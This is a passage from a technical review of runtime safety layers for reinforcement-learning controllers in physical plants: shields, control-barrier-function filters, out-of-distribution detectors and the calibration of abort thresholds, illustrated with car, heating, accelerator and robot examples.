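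*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that requirement. It assumes that the engineer knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. The method estimates each probability as a range from the learned controller's experience, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

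How far ahead the shield calculates mattered a great deal in two simulated tasks. In the first, the controller chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. In the second, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The shield's limit was 5 per cent in both.

| Steps ahead | Roads: reward | Roads: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs |
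|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 125 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 5.21 | 2.7% |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, the shield checks each step separately, without counting the risk already taken. Small risks therefore add up over a long run, and more than 5 per cent of runs can end badly.

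The adaptive shield is also poorly suited to training on a real plant. Until the first update, the robust version classifies nearly every action as too risky and mostly uses its fallback, which allows the safest available actions. To collect enough data, Brorholt and colleagues let the controller pick a random action 5 per cent of the time, including actions that the shield would block.

### The closest safe command

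A steering angle or heater setting has too many possible values to list, so a safety filter works with a function instead. As with the barrier certificates used for switching, engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive in a set of safe states. A control barrier function is an h for which some available command always satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the plant stays inside.

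Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined this condition with performance goals in a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared cost and linear constraints. If the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter receives the learned command u_L and solves:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

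over the commands the actuators can deliver. The answer is the closest command that satisfies the condition.

Take a car moving towards a wall at v = 2 m/s, able to accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². With d as the distance to the wall, Hobbs and colleagues use h = 2d − v², which is zero when full braking would stop the car exactly at the wall. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

−2v(1 + u) + 2d − v² ≥ 0

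At 3 m from the wall, h is 2 and the condition becomes u ≤ −0.5. If the learned controller commands full acceleration, the filter brakes at 0.5 m/s² instead. If the controller commands braking at 0.7 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. At the same speed, the filter allows full acceleration at 6 m, allows coasting but no acceleration at 4 m, and requires full braking at 2 m. Choosing α(h) = 2h would delay the first restriction from 6 m to 4 m and make the correction more abrupt.

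Hobbs and colleagues simulated this kind of car with a main controller that always commanded full acceleration. The Simplex versions switched between full acceleration and full braking, while the filters reduced acceleration gradually. The filters were slightly more cautious because α makes them intervene before the last moment.

The choice of h matters as much as the optimisation. If an engineer used the distance to the wall as h, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration u, so the filter could not enforce the condition through the command. Extended barrier functions handle such cases, but they can require more than the actuators can deliver, which leaves the optimisation with no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that certify in advance that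 a solution exists throughout a region. Their main results cover plants with linear dynamics and linear safety limits. In suitable cases, their filter only has to limit the command to a computed range, so no optimisation runs during operation.

### Checking for a safe continuation

A predictive safety filter simulates the learned command for one step, then searches for further commands that would keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a small set of states where it can stay. If the filter finds such a sequence, it lets the learned command through. This method does not need a single function that describes the whole safe set. Model predictive shielding is the simplest version and uses a fixed backup controller to supply the further commands.

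When the car is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, a predictive filter would allow the full-acceleration command that the barrier filter turned into braking. After a tenth of a second at full acceleration, the car would be about 2.80 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s, and it could then stop in 2.21 m. If it started at 2.3 m, the same command would leave 2.10 m, less than it needs to stop. The simple version of the filter would switch to full braking. A version that searches for the closest acceptable first command would reduce the acceleration to about 0.48 m/s² and brake later.

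The safety layer can also search for the continuation itself. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a small spacecraft has to stay at least 0.5 km from another craft, and its speed limit falls as it gets closer. A state counts as safe if an optimiser finds thrust commands that lead to an orbit on which the craft would stay clear without further thrust. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single fixed manoeuvre would, but the optimiser has to finish within the control period.

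### Recovery with an uncertain model

All these checks need a model of the plant. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learn one from data and include the model's uncertainty in the test. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction, with a larger variance where it has seen little data. When the test fails, the shield gives control to a simple linear backup controller instead of searching for a nearby command. It returns control to the learned controller as soon as the test passes.

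The test forecasts the next N steps and represents each future state by an ellipsoid around the predicted mean. Every ellipsoid must lie within the safety limits, and the last must lie inside a set where the backup controller can hold the plant. For a limit b on one variable, the requirement is

μ + zσ ≤ b

where μ is the predicted value, σ its standard deviation and z a safety factor, 3.82 by default. In a simulated pole-balancing task the pole may tilt by at most 0.2095 radians (12 degrees). If the forecast is 0.15 radians with a standard deviation of 0.01, the upper end is 0.188 and the learned controller stays in charge. With a standard deviation of 0.02 the upper end is 0.226, so the backup takes over, although the forecast itself has not changed.

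The guarantee adds up the allowed risk of each step. For a 1,000-step task with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the run should be safe with at least 90 per cent probability. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because z covers one limit at one moment and each test involves several limits over many moments. The proof also assumes that the forecasts are close to normally distributed. In a task with an obstacle, Goodall and Belardinelli's statistical checks rejected that assumption at every step from 12 to 20. The backup controller and its safe set must exist beforehand. Goodall and Belardinelli computed both from known equations, so they knew more about the plant than their use of a learned model might imply.

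The results were good all the same. By the end of training, the shielded controller was safe in every evaluation on all ten simulated tasks. It had broken limits earlier, before the model was accurate. Two comparison methods, CPO and PPO-Lag, which limit violations only on average, often earned more but were less safe:

| Task | Shielded: reward | Shielded: safe runs | CPO: reward | CPO: safe runs | PPO-Lag: reward | PPO-Lag: safe runs |
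|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 | 100% | 152.0 | 98.0% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Drive up a hill | 91.3 | 100% | −30.4 | 99.5% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Pass a difficult obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 15.3 | 93.9% | 34.2 | 0% |

Slow action selection is an obstacle to using this method on hardware. In the pole task, selecting one action took 1.65 s with a 20-step forecast and 6.5 s with a 100-step forecast, and a real pole would have fallen before either calculation finished.

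In the tenth task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot. The robot still received the full reward for staying upright, and this counts as perfect safety.

### Correction compared with handover

When a competent controller makes occasional small errors, correcting its commands is less disruptive than handing over control. The car in the example loses a little acceleration, while a handover might bring it to a stop and keep it there until the conditions for returning control are met. A filter based on a control barrier function also needs no backup controller in normal operation and can use any safe command the actuators allow.

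A switch that checks a precomputed region needs less computation during operation than a filter, which usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step. A predictive filter may have to plan a whole manoeuvre. Most of a shield's computation happens at the design stage, but its table grows quickly with the number of variables in the model.

Correction also depends on the model for longer than switching does. A Simplex system uses the model to determine when to switch, and after that the backup controller's feedback can compensate for moderate errors. A filter uses the model to calculate each corrected command, often while the plant is close to a limit. Suppose the car's brakes are wet and can slow it by only 0.5 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, but the filter's model still uses 1 m/s², so the filter lets the car coast when the wall is 4 m away. The filter then brakes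 gradually harder, but by the time it commands 0.5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, the car is about 2.4 m from the wall and still moving at 1.76 m/s. It needs 3.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall. A switch using the same wrong model would fail too, so the argument for handover is stronger when the backup was designed for weak brakes.

A filter cannot make a command safe when no safe command exists. In that case, the probabilistic shields allow the least dangerous actions, and a predictive filter can follow the last plan that passed its check. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when a barrier filter's optimization problem has no solution. A safety layer that corrects commands therefore still needs a handover and an interlock behind it.

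### When the filter never stops correcting

The closest safe command is useful only if the original command was reasonable. On the factory heating network, a filter could keep the buffer tank between 45 and 85 °C while a failing learned controller held it at 84 °C all night or kept switching the boiler on and off. This would waste gas and wear out the boiler without violating any of the filter's limits. The conventional rules would regulate the tank properly because they have a target as well as limits.

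Constant correction also tends to keep the plant near its limits. If the car's learned controller keeps commanding acceleration, the filter will bring the car to rest at the wall and hold it there, with no margin for a sensor error. A backup controller could stop the car farther from the wall. Jin and colleagues warn that shields that intervene only at the last moment can make a plant oscillate at the edge of the safe set or leave a robot stuck.

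A robot can get stuck even with a perfect model. Suppose its target is directly behind a round pillar and the learned controller always steers straight at the target. When the robot reaches the pillar, the safe command closest to the controller's is to stop. Going around would also be safe, but it is further from the controller's command, so the robot stays where it is. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises such undesired resting points. It also covers limit cycles, in which the plant repeats the same motion forever, and trajectories that grow without bound.

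Operators may not notice any of this, because a filtered plant can look normal from outside. A handover is a visible event that somebody can investigate. A filter can provide similar information if it records its corrections, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long a safety layer is active and how much it changes the commands. Engineers could then hand over control when the corrections become too large or last too long, even though each corrected command is still safe.

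## How can a learned controller tell that it is outside its competence?

Most of the safety layers described so far check the state of the plant or the effect of a command on it, but not whether current conditions resemble those in the learned controller's training. Such a check could trigger a handover while the plant is still far from any limit and the backup controller has plenty of room to work.

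### Near a limit, unfamiliar, or about to fail

A plant near a limit, an unfamiliar input and a controller about to fail are three different conditions, though people often treat them as one. On the heating network's buffer tank, each can occur without the other two.

On a summer afternoon the tank may reach 84 °C, just below its upper limit of 85 °C. If this state occurred hundreds of times in training and the controller always responds by switching the boiler off, the state is familiar and nothing is about to go wrong.

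If the factory adds a machine that draws hot water at night, the controller receives a pattern of readings that never occurred in training. But the tank, at 65 °C, is not near any limit, and the controller's usual response of heating more as the water cools may still work well.

Suppose the training simulator left out the heavy demand on Monday mornings. At five o'clock on Monday the tank is at 60 °C, every reading is ordinary, and the controller leaves the boiler off, as it learned to do at that hour. The water will be too cold by seven.

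The recoverable set describes the limits of safe recovery, while most of the other signals that engineers use measure unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity matters for safety even when the controller copes, because new conditions can also invalidate the plant model used to calculate the recoverable set. But a system that hands over control whenever something is new will make many spurious trips and still miss dangers in familiar conditions, such as those on the cold Monday.

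### Why a network's own confidence is a poor guide

A network that chooses among a few settings usually computes a score sᵢ for each setting i and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives setting i the probability e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ). A high probability does not necessarily mean that the network is competent to make the choice.

Suppose a network switches a boiler on or off according to the temperature T of the returning water. In training, T ranged from 40 to 60 °C, and the network learned to score "off" above "on" by 0.2 × (T − 50). At 60 °C it chooses "off" with 88 per cent probability. If the sensor fails and reads 100 °C, that probability rises to 99.995 per cent, even though no such reading occurred in training and the water may be cold.

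Training adjusts the scores only where there are data. Many networks consist of linear pieces, so the gap between two scores can keep growing linearly beyond the data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) cites early research in which neural classifiers gave high confidence to anomalous inputs. But Kang and colleagues found a drift towards a constant output, which usually means lower confidence. An engineer therefore cannot count on confidence either rising or falling outside the data. A controller that outputs a single heater setting gives no measure of confidence.

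### Distance from the training data

A more direct approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

In this formula, z is the input as a list of numbers, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of that data, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. For example, heater power and water flow might normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.5, but if power is 1.5 above and flow is 1.5 below, d is 6.7, even though each reading is ordinary by itself.

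For images or long lists of readings, engineers often compute z with a network that compresses the input into fewer numbers, called its latent representation. The method takes little compute. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies it to the internal features of large robot controllers and recommends it as a default because it needs no further training.

The distance formula assumes that familiar inputs form a single ellipsoidal cloud. If they form two clusters, the empty space between them counts as familiar. The compression can also discard the details that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A sensor whose readings arrive ten steps late still produces familiar values, so distance alone will not reveal the delay.

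### Switching on latent distance in a particle accelerator

In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) use this distance to choose between a learned controller and a backup. They simulated the low-energy section of a linear accelerator, where 22 magnets focus the beam. If the magnets are set poorly, the beam widens until it strikes the pipe. The learned controller sets the magnet strengths based on the beam's horizontal and vertical size, and the slopes of both, at 4,000 points along the line. It was trained by reinforcement learning on many different incoming beams, but never with a magnet in the wrong place.

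The backup is extremum seeking, which needs no model of the plant. It varies each magnet's strength Qᵢ at its own frequency ωᵢ and measures a score V for the quality of the beam. Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*, give the rule as

dQᵢ/dt = √(αωᵢ) · cos(ωᵢt − kV)

where α and k are constants. Changes in V shift the timing of the oscillation, and over many cycles each strength drifts in the direction that raises V. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, no strength can change faster than √(αωᵢ). The drawbacks are that the search is slow with many magnets and can settle on a setting that is only locally the best.

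To build the detector, Saxena and Scheinker generated 700,000 beam profiles by randomly varying the magnets around one expert-tuned setting. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each profile into three numbers and reconstructs the profile from them. Training also pulls those numbers towards a standard normal distribution, so d² is the sum of their squares. The learned controller stays in control while d² is at or below a threshold τ, and extremum seeking takes over when d² exceeds τ.

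They then moved one magnet by up to a metre and compared 128 of the resulting profiles with 8,192 ordinary ones. As the magnet moved, the beam developed sharp bulges and the distance rose, reaching 5 or 6 at large displacements, compared with roughly 2 to 4 in the middle of the ordinary profiles. The detector received only the beam profile, so the profile alone contains evidence of the moved magnet.

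This is weaker evidence for a working switch than it may seem. Saxena and Scheinker set no value for τ and report no detection or false-alarm rates. It is also unclear whether the plotted distances are squared. Assuming the three numbers follow a standard normal distribution, 11 to 17 per cent of ordinary profiles would score as high as the displaced magnet did if the distances are squared. If they are not, fewer than one in 60,000 would reach 5, but then the values of 2 to 4 for ordinary profiles are surprisingly high. The detector also measures distance from profiles near the expert's setting, and the controller may have learned from different ones.

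The study has no control results. Saxena and Scheinker leave tests of the complete closed loop to future work, and nothing ran on hardware.

The 2025 study by Saxena and colleagues did close the loop, also in simulation, but it based the switch on a limit. Extremum seeking took over when the beam's average radius reached 70 per cent of the permitted 25.4 mm. Over 500 steps, the researchers varied the strengths of two magnets that the controllers could not adjust and shifted one of them by up to 150 mm. The learned controller kept its reward near 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, until the shift reached about 100 mm. Its reward then fell, and extremum seeking took over. The combined system kept its reward well above 0.6, returned control to the learned controller as the magnet moved back, and earned more total reward than either controller alone.

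The learned controller was still doing well for the first 60 steps of that shift, even though the conditions were unfamiliar, so a sensitive novelty detector might have taken control away for no benefit. But a limit on the average radius can miss a narrow bulge that touches the pipe. The latent distance uses the whole profile, so an accelerator could reasonably use it alongside the radius limit.

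### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. Their predictions agree where the data constrain them and tend to spread out elsewhere, so the spread can measure how unfamiliar an input is. This measure fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is a real risk because they usually share their design and most of their data. If their predictions all approach the same constant on unfamiliar inputs, the spread could even shrink.

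*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) describes SODA-MPC, which drives a simulated car towards a pedestrian crossing. SODA-MPC uses a learned ensemble to predict where the pedestrian will go. It controls the car with conventional model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again.

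Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14 positions. The monitor computes the covariance matrix of the ten predictions and takes its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction where they differ most. If this variance exceeds 0.012, a threshold derived from 100 held-out data points, the planner ignores the predictions and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 m/s.

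The tests used ten recorded crossings and ten altered versions in which the pedestrian walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs at the car. SODA-MPC never hit the pedestrian, and it got past the pedestrian in 60 per cent of the normal crossings. A version that always relied on the networks got past in 70 per cent, but it collided when the pedestrian ran at the car. A version that always planned for the worst case was safe but consistently failed to reach its destination.

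The monitor flagged 210 of 230 checks (91.3 per cent) after the pedestrian's behaviour changed, and raised 12 false alarms in 270 checks (4.4 per cent) of normal walking. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change, so the monitor was two checks late in every run. Contreras and colleagues use a replanning interval of about 0.2 seconds, so detection comes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after the change. At its initial speed of 10 m/s, the car would travel 4 to 6 metres in that time. The fallback has to allow for that delay, just as in a Simplex system.

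They also tested the idea on Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model, using recorded traffic. The signal in that test was the spread within one model's predictions. It caught 91.7 per cent of altered pedestrian paths but also flagged 13.9 per cent of normal ones. The car followed its recorded route throughout, so this tested only detection.

The fallback's safety depends on the assumed top speed. A cyclist crossing at 7 m/s could leave the region the planner treats as reachable, no matter how quickly the monitor responded.

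### Prediction error of a dynamics model

An ensemble's spread shows how uncertain a prediction is before anyone knows the outcome. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and command, and the difference between that prediction and what the plant did provides a signal afterwards.

A 35 kW heater running for three minutes in a well-insulated 1,000-litre tank should warm the water by about 1.5 °C. A thermometer that has slipped out of its pocket might show a rise of only 0.9 °C. A distance test could pass that reading, even though it differs from the predicted rise by 0.6 °C.

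A large prediction error is ambiguous, though. Someone may have opened a hot tap, or the model may be poor at predicting that part of the plant's operation. The error also appears only after the plant has responded. It can stay small in unfamiliar states if the plant still behaves predictably there, even when the learned controller can't choose suitable actions.

### Value estimates and lack of progress

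Distance, disagreement and prediction error say little about whether the task will succeed. A value function addresses that directly. It estimates the total future reward from a state,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Many reinforcement-learning methods train such an estimator, called a critic, alongside the controller. Saxena and colleagues' method does so, but they use the critic only in training. An engineer could keep it running and hand over control when the estimate falls well below its usual level. A failure critic is similar, but estimates the probability of failure instead.

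A critic usually learns from the same experience as the controller, so it can have the same gaps. A critic trained in the simulator without Monday mornings would predict warm water at seven o'clock on a Monday. Training on real failures would help, but Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) note in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are far too many kinds to collect.

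A monitor can also check for lack of progress. If the heater has run at full power for half an hour and the tank is no warmer, something is wrong, whatever the cause. This check requires little knowledge of the controller, but it takes time, and a slow success can look like a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore separates stalled tasks from erratic behaviour, which needs a faster detector because a robot may knock something over. To detect erratic behaviour, it compares successive plans where they overlap in time. A robot accumulates a high score if it repeatedly changes its plan for the same movement.

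### Which signals detect faults?

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues introduced nine kinds of fault into runs of a simulated lunar lander and compared eight detectors. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a step with a fault higher than a fault-free step, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared steps at the same point in the run because some scores rise towards the end of every flight. Matching the steps this way lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

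The error of an ensemble of dynamics models ranked highest, at 0.87. But its alarm took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to go off, because its threshold was the highest score in fault-free validation data. Delayed readings were hard for every detector, and the best reached only 0.70.

In a later study, Mittag and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. The table gives averages for some of the detectors. The false-alarm column is for a threshold that catches 95 per cent of faulty steps, and the delay column is for one that flags about 5 per cent of fault-free steps.

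| Signal | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward prediction, smoothed | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 µs |
| Prediction error, ensemble of models | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 µs |
| Prediction error, single model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 µs |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 µs |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 µs |

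The top detector combines a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. The backward model added nothing useful, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward model alone. Averaging the score over 20 steps helped more. For faults of medium severity, it raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Mittag and colleagues also compared each score with the normal value for that moment in a run, which would be harder on a continuously running plant with no fixed starting point. The Mahalanobis detector worked mostly on raw states, so its low rank is weak evidence about distances in a learned latent space.

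These results concern faults, which do not always make the controller fail. For three of the four fault types used for the table, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded readings after the run had finished. The controller never acted on the altered readings, so they could not have made it fail.

### Which signals predict failure?

Römer and colleagues tested this on five robot tasks, two of them on real robots. They sorted runs by whether conditions were familiar and whether the robot succeeded, so that a detector would score lower for flagging unfamiliar conditions in which the robot still succeeded. The controllers learned from human demonstrations and generate their actions partly at random, so researchers can sample many plans for the same situation.

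The entropy of the sampled plans is a further signal. It is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups and high when they are scattered. Variance would be misleading here, because it is large when half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though every plan may be good.

Römer and colleagues combined entropy with a novelty score. The novelty score measures how badly one network, trained on familiar inputs, copies the outputs of a fixed random network, since it makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. Their system predicts failure only if entropy and novelty are both high over a short period. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

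| Signal | Balanced accuracy | Average time of warning (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: distance to clusters of familiar inputs | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Novelty: copying a random network | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Novelty and entropy together | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The cluster-based detector warned early because it flagged nearly everything, including 76 per cent of successful runs. The best version required both signals, novelty and entropy, before raising an alarm. It caught 91 per cent of failures but would still have interrupted 35 per cent of successful runs. When either signal was enough, the system caught practically every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successful runs. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and type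 of threshold by its results on these same tasks.

Adding up a score from the start of the run improved accuracy, but mostly because failed runs last longer. The warning then came too late to be of much use for a handover.

Other recent results also indicate that novelty alone is a weak predictor. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five novelty detectors monitored a large pretrained robot controller that completed 40 per cent of its tasks. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks used in developing the detectors and from 0.55 to 0.70 on new tasks. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.64 and 0.61 respectively.

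Examples of failure help a controller recognise when it is outside its competence. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses prediction models of both successful and failed runs and treats a run that fits neither as new. Classifying cases as success, known failure or novelty by their prediction error in the latent space was about 91 per cent accurate. Using the Mahalanobis distance detected every novel case, but the threshold tended to overfit the data used to set it.

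The entropy of sampled plans, the most successful signal in Römer and colleagues' tests, cannot be computed for every learned controller. The accelerator's controller gives only one command for each beam profile, so it provides no set of plans to compare.

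## Where should the threshold for an abort be set?

An engineer has to decide how high signals such as latent distance and prediction error may go before the learned controller loses command. A low threshold causes spurious trips, while a high one misses necessary aborts. The choice matters most for aborts, because a spurious one wastes a whole run.

Suppose a monitor checks a plant 1,000 times a second and raises a false alarm on 1 check in 100,000. A 10-second run contains 10,000 checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarm in a run is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5 per cent, so about 9.5 per cent of runs end needlessly.

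Suppose also that 1 run in 100 needs an abort and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of those. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 need an abort and 95 of those get one. About 942 of the other 9,900 are aborted unnecessarily, so only about 9 per cent of the 1,037 aborts are justified. For half of the aborts to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million checks.

The monitor may still be worth having. If a missed abort costs 100 times as much as a shutdown, the 1,037 shutdowns prevent damage equal to the cost of 9,500 shutdowns. If a missed abort costs only five times as much, the shutdowns cost more than twice what they save. The cost of a shutdown should include the risk of restarting the plant.

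*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold from labelled data. One maximises the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events caught. The other guarantees that the monitor catches a chosen share of events, because in safety work a miss is often worse than a false alarm.

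### Correlated checks and delay

Successive checks are rarely independent. A burst of sensor noise that lasts a tenth of a second, for example, affects 100 checks in a row. If false alarms always came in bursts of 100, the same rate per check would produce one burst in every 1,000 runs, so only 0.1 per cent of runs would end needlessly and about 90 per cent of aborts would be justified. In the worst case, no run would have more than one false alarm, and 10 per cent of runs would end needlessly. Independent checks come close to this worst case. Engineers therefore need to measure the share of runs that have a false alarm, because the rate per check doesn't determine it.

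Correlation between checks also weakens the common remedy of waiting for several alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, three in a row would almost never happen by chance, but a noise burst produces 100. Waiting for 200 would filter out the burst but delay the handover by 0.2 s, which is far too long for a fast, unstable plant.

Statisticians who study change detection measure this trade-off by the average run length, which is the mean number of checks before a false alarm, and the average delay between a real change and the alarm. If the checks are independent, the monitor above has an average run length of 100,000 checks, or 100 seconds. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that some methods instead limit the probability of a false alarm, which often lengthens the delay.

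Some guarantees about false alarms hold even when the data are not independent. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises an older procedure that starts a new statistical test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If each test has at most a probability α of ever rejecting it wrongly, the average run length before a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/α. The delay in detecting a real change still depends on the correlation. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, studied measurements that each depend partly on the one before and found that, for a given average run length, the change is hardest to detect at one particular strength of post-change correlation.

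### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from recorded runs and limits false alarms over a whole run. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record n good runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of good runs that may end in a false alarm and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
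4. During operation, abort when the score exceeds that value.

With 99 good runs and an α of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the runs' highest scores. The highest score of a new good run is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the recorded ones. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. This holds however the scores are distributed, provided the runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing those scores. Checks within a run can be correlated to any degree, because each run contributes only its highest score.

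The method needs many good runs when the tolerance is small. With fewer than 19 good runs and a 5 per cent tolerance, k is larger than n, so no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 good runs.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a failure monitor on a two-armed robot that plugged in cables in a data centre while a technician steered it from over 7,000 miles away. The monitor scored how uncertain a prediction model was about what would happen next. They aimed to pass 85 per cent of good runs, but had only seven good runs. Over 32 ways of dividing the data, the monitor passed 87.9 per cent of good runs on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and flagged 95.1 per cent of failures. The spread is unsurprising, because one run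 out of seven accounts for 14 percentage points.

Even with plenty of data, the 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out. Roughly two-thirds of thresholds set from 99 runs will have a true false-alarm rate between about 3 and 7 per cent. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it without detecting anything.

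Römer and colleagues call the highest-score method simple but conservative. If a robot's score always peaks when it grasps an object, the threshold must be above that peak, which makes it too high for the rest of the run. The alternative is a time-varying threshold. Engineers use half of the good runs to find the average score at each moment, and the other half to find how far a good run strays from that average. This method suits continuously running plants poorly, as does any method that compares runs moment by moment.

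### When conditions shift

A threshold calibrated on the heating network in summer may be wrong in winter, when the building draws more heat. More than 5 per cent of good runs will end in a false alarm if the new conditions raise their scores, while the monitor will miss more faults if scores fall. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the threshold for new robot tasks came from successful runs of old ones, so the guarantee was only approximate for the new tasks, where it was most needed.

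Recalibrating in the new conditions is often practical because it takes far fewer examples than retraining a network. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, did this for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. It had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and its estimates became useless in heavy rain.

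They calibrated on faults, so their guarantee limits missed alarms. A fault meant a heading error above 7 degrees or a position error above 1.3 m. From each calibration run they kept the monitor's score at the first fault. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance δ of 5 per cent, the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds the fifth lowest of those 99. The probability of missing a new fault is at most

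δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV

where m is the number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance between conditions at the first fault in calibration and in operation, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the conditions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A TV of 0.2 would raise the limit from 6 to 26 per cent, and nobody can put a tight bound on TV without further assumptions.

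The handover itself can cause such a shift, because a system that stops at the first alarm visits different states from one that carries on. Sinha and colleagues therefore collected their calibration runs with the same controller they later tested, and triggered its fallback using the simulator's true positions.

### Keeping a way out

An alarm is useful only if the plant can still reach safety without the failed component. Fallback-safe MPC plans two sequences of commands at every step. One continues the task using the network's estimates. The other leads to a recovery region, where the plant can stay safe using only sensors that do not depend on the network. Both begin with the same command, so a stored recovery plan is ready if the alarm sounds at the next step, as in Black-Box Simplex. The calculation allows for disturbances and the network's normal errors.

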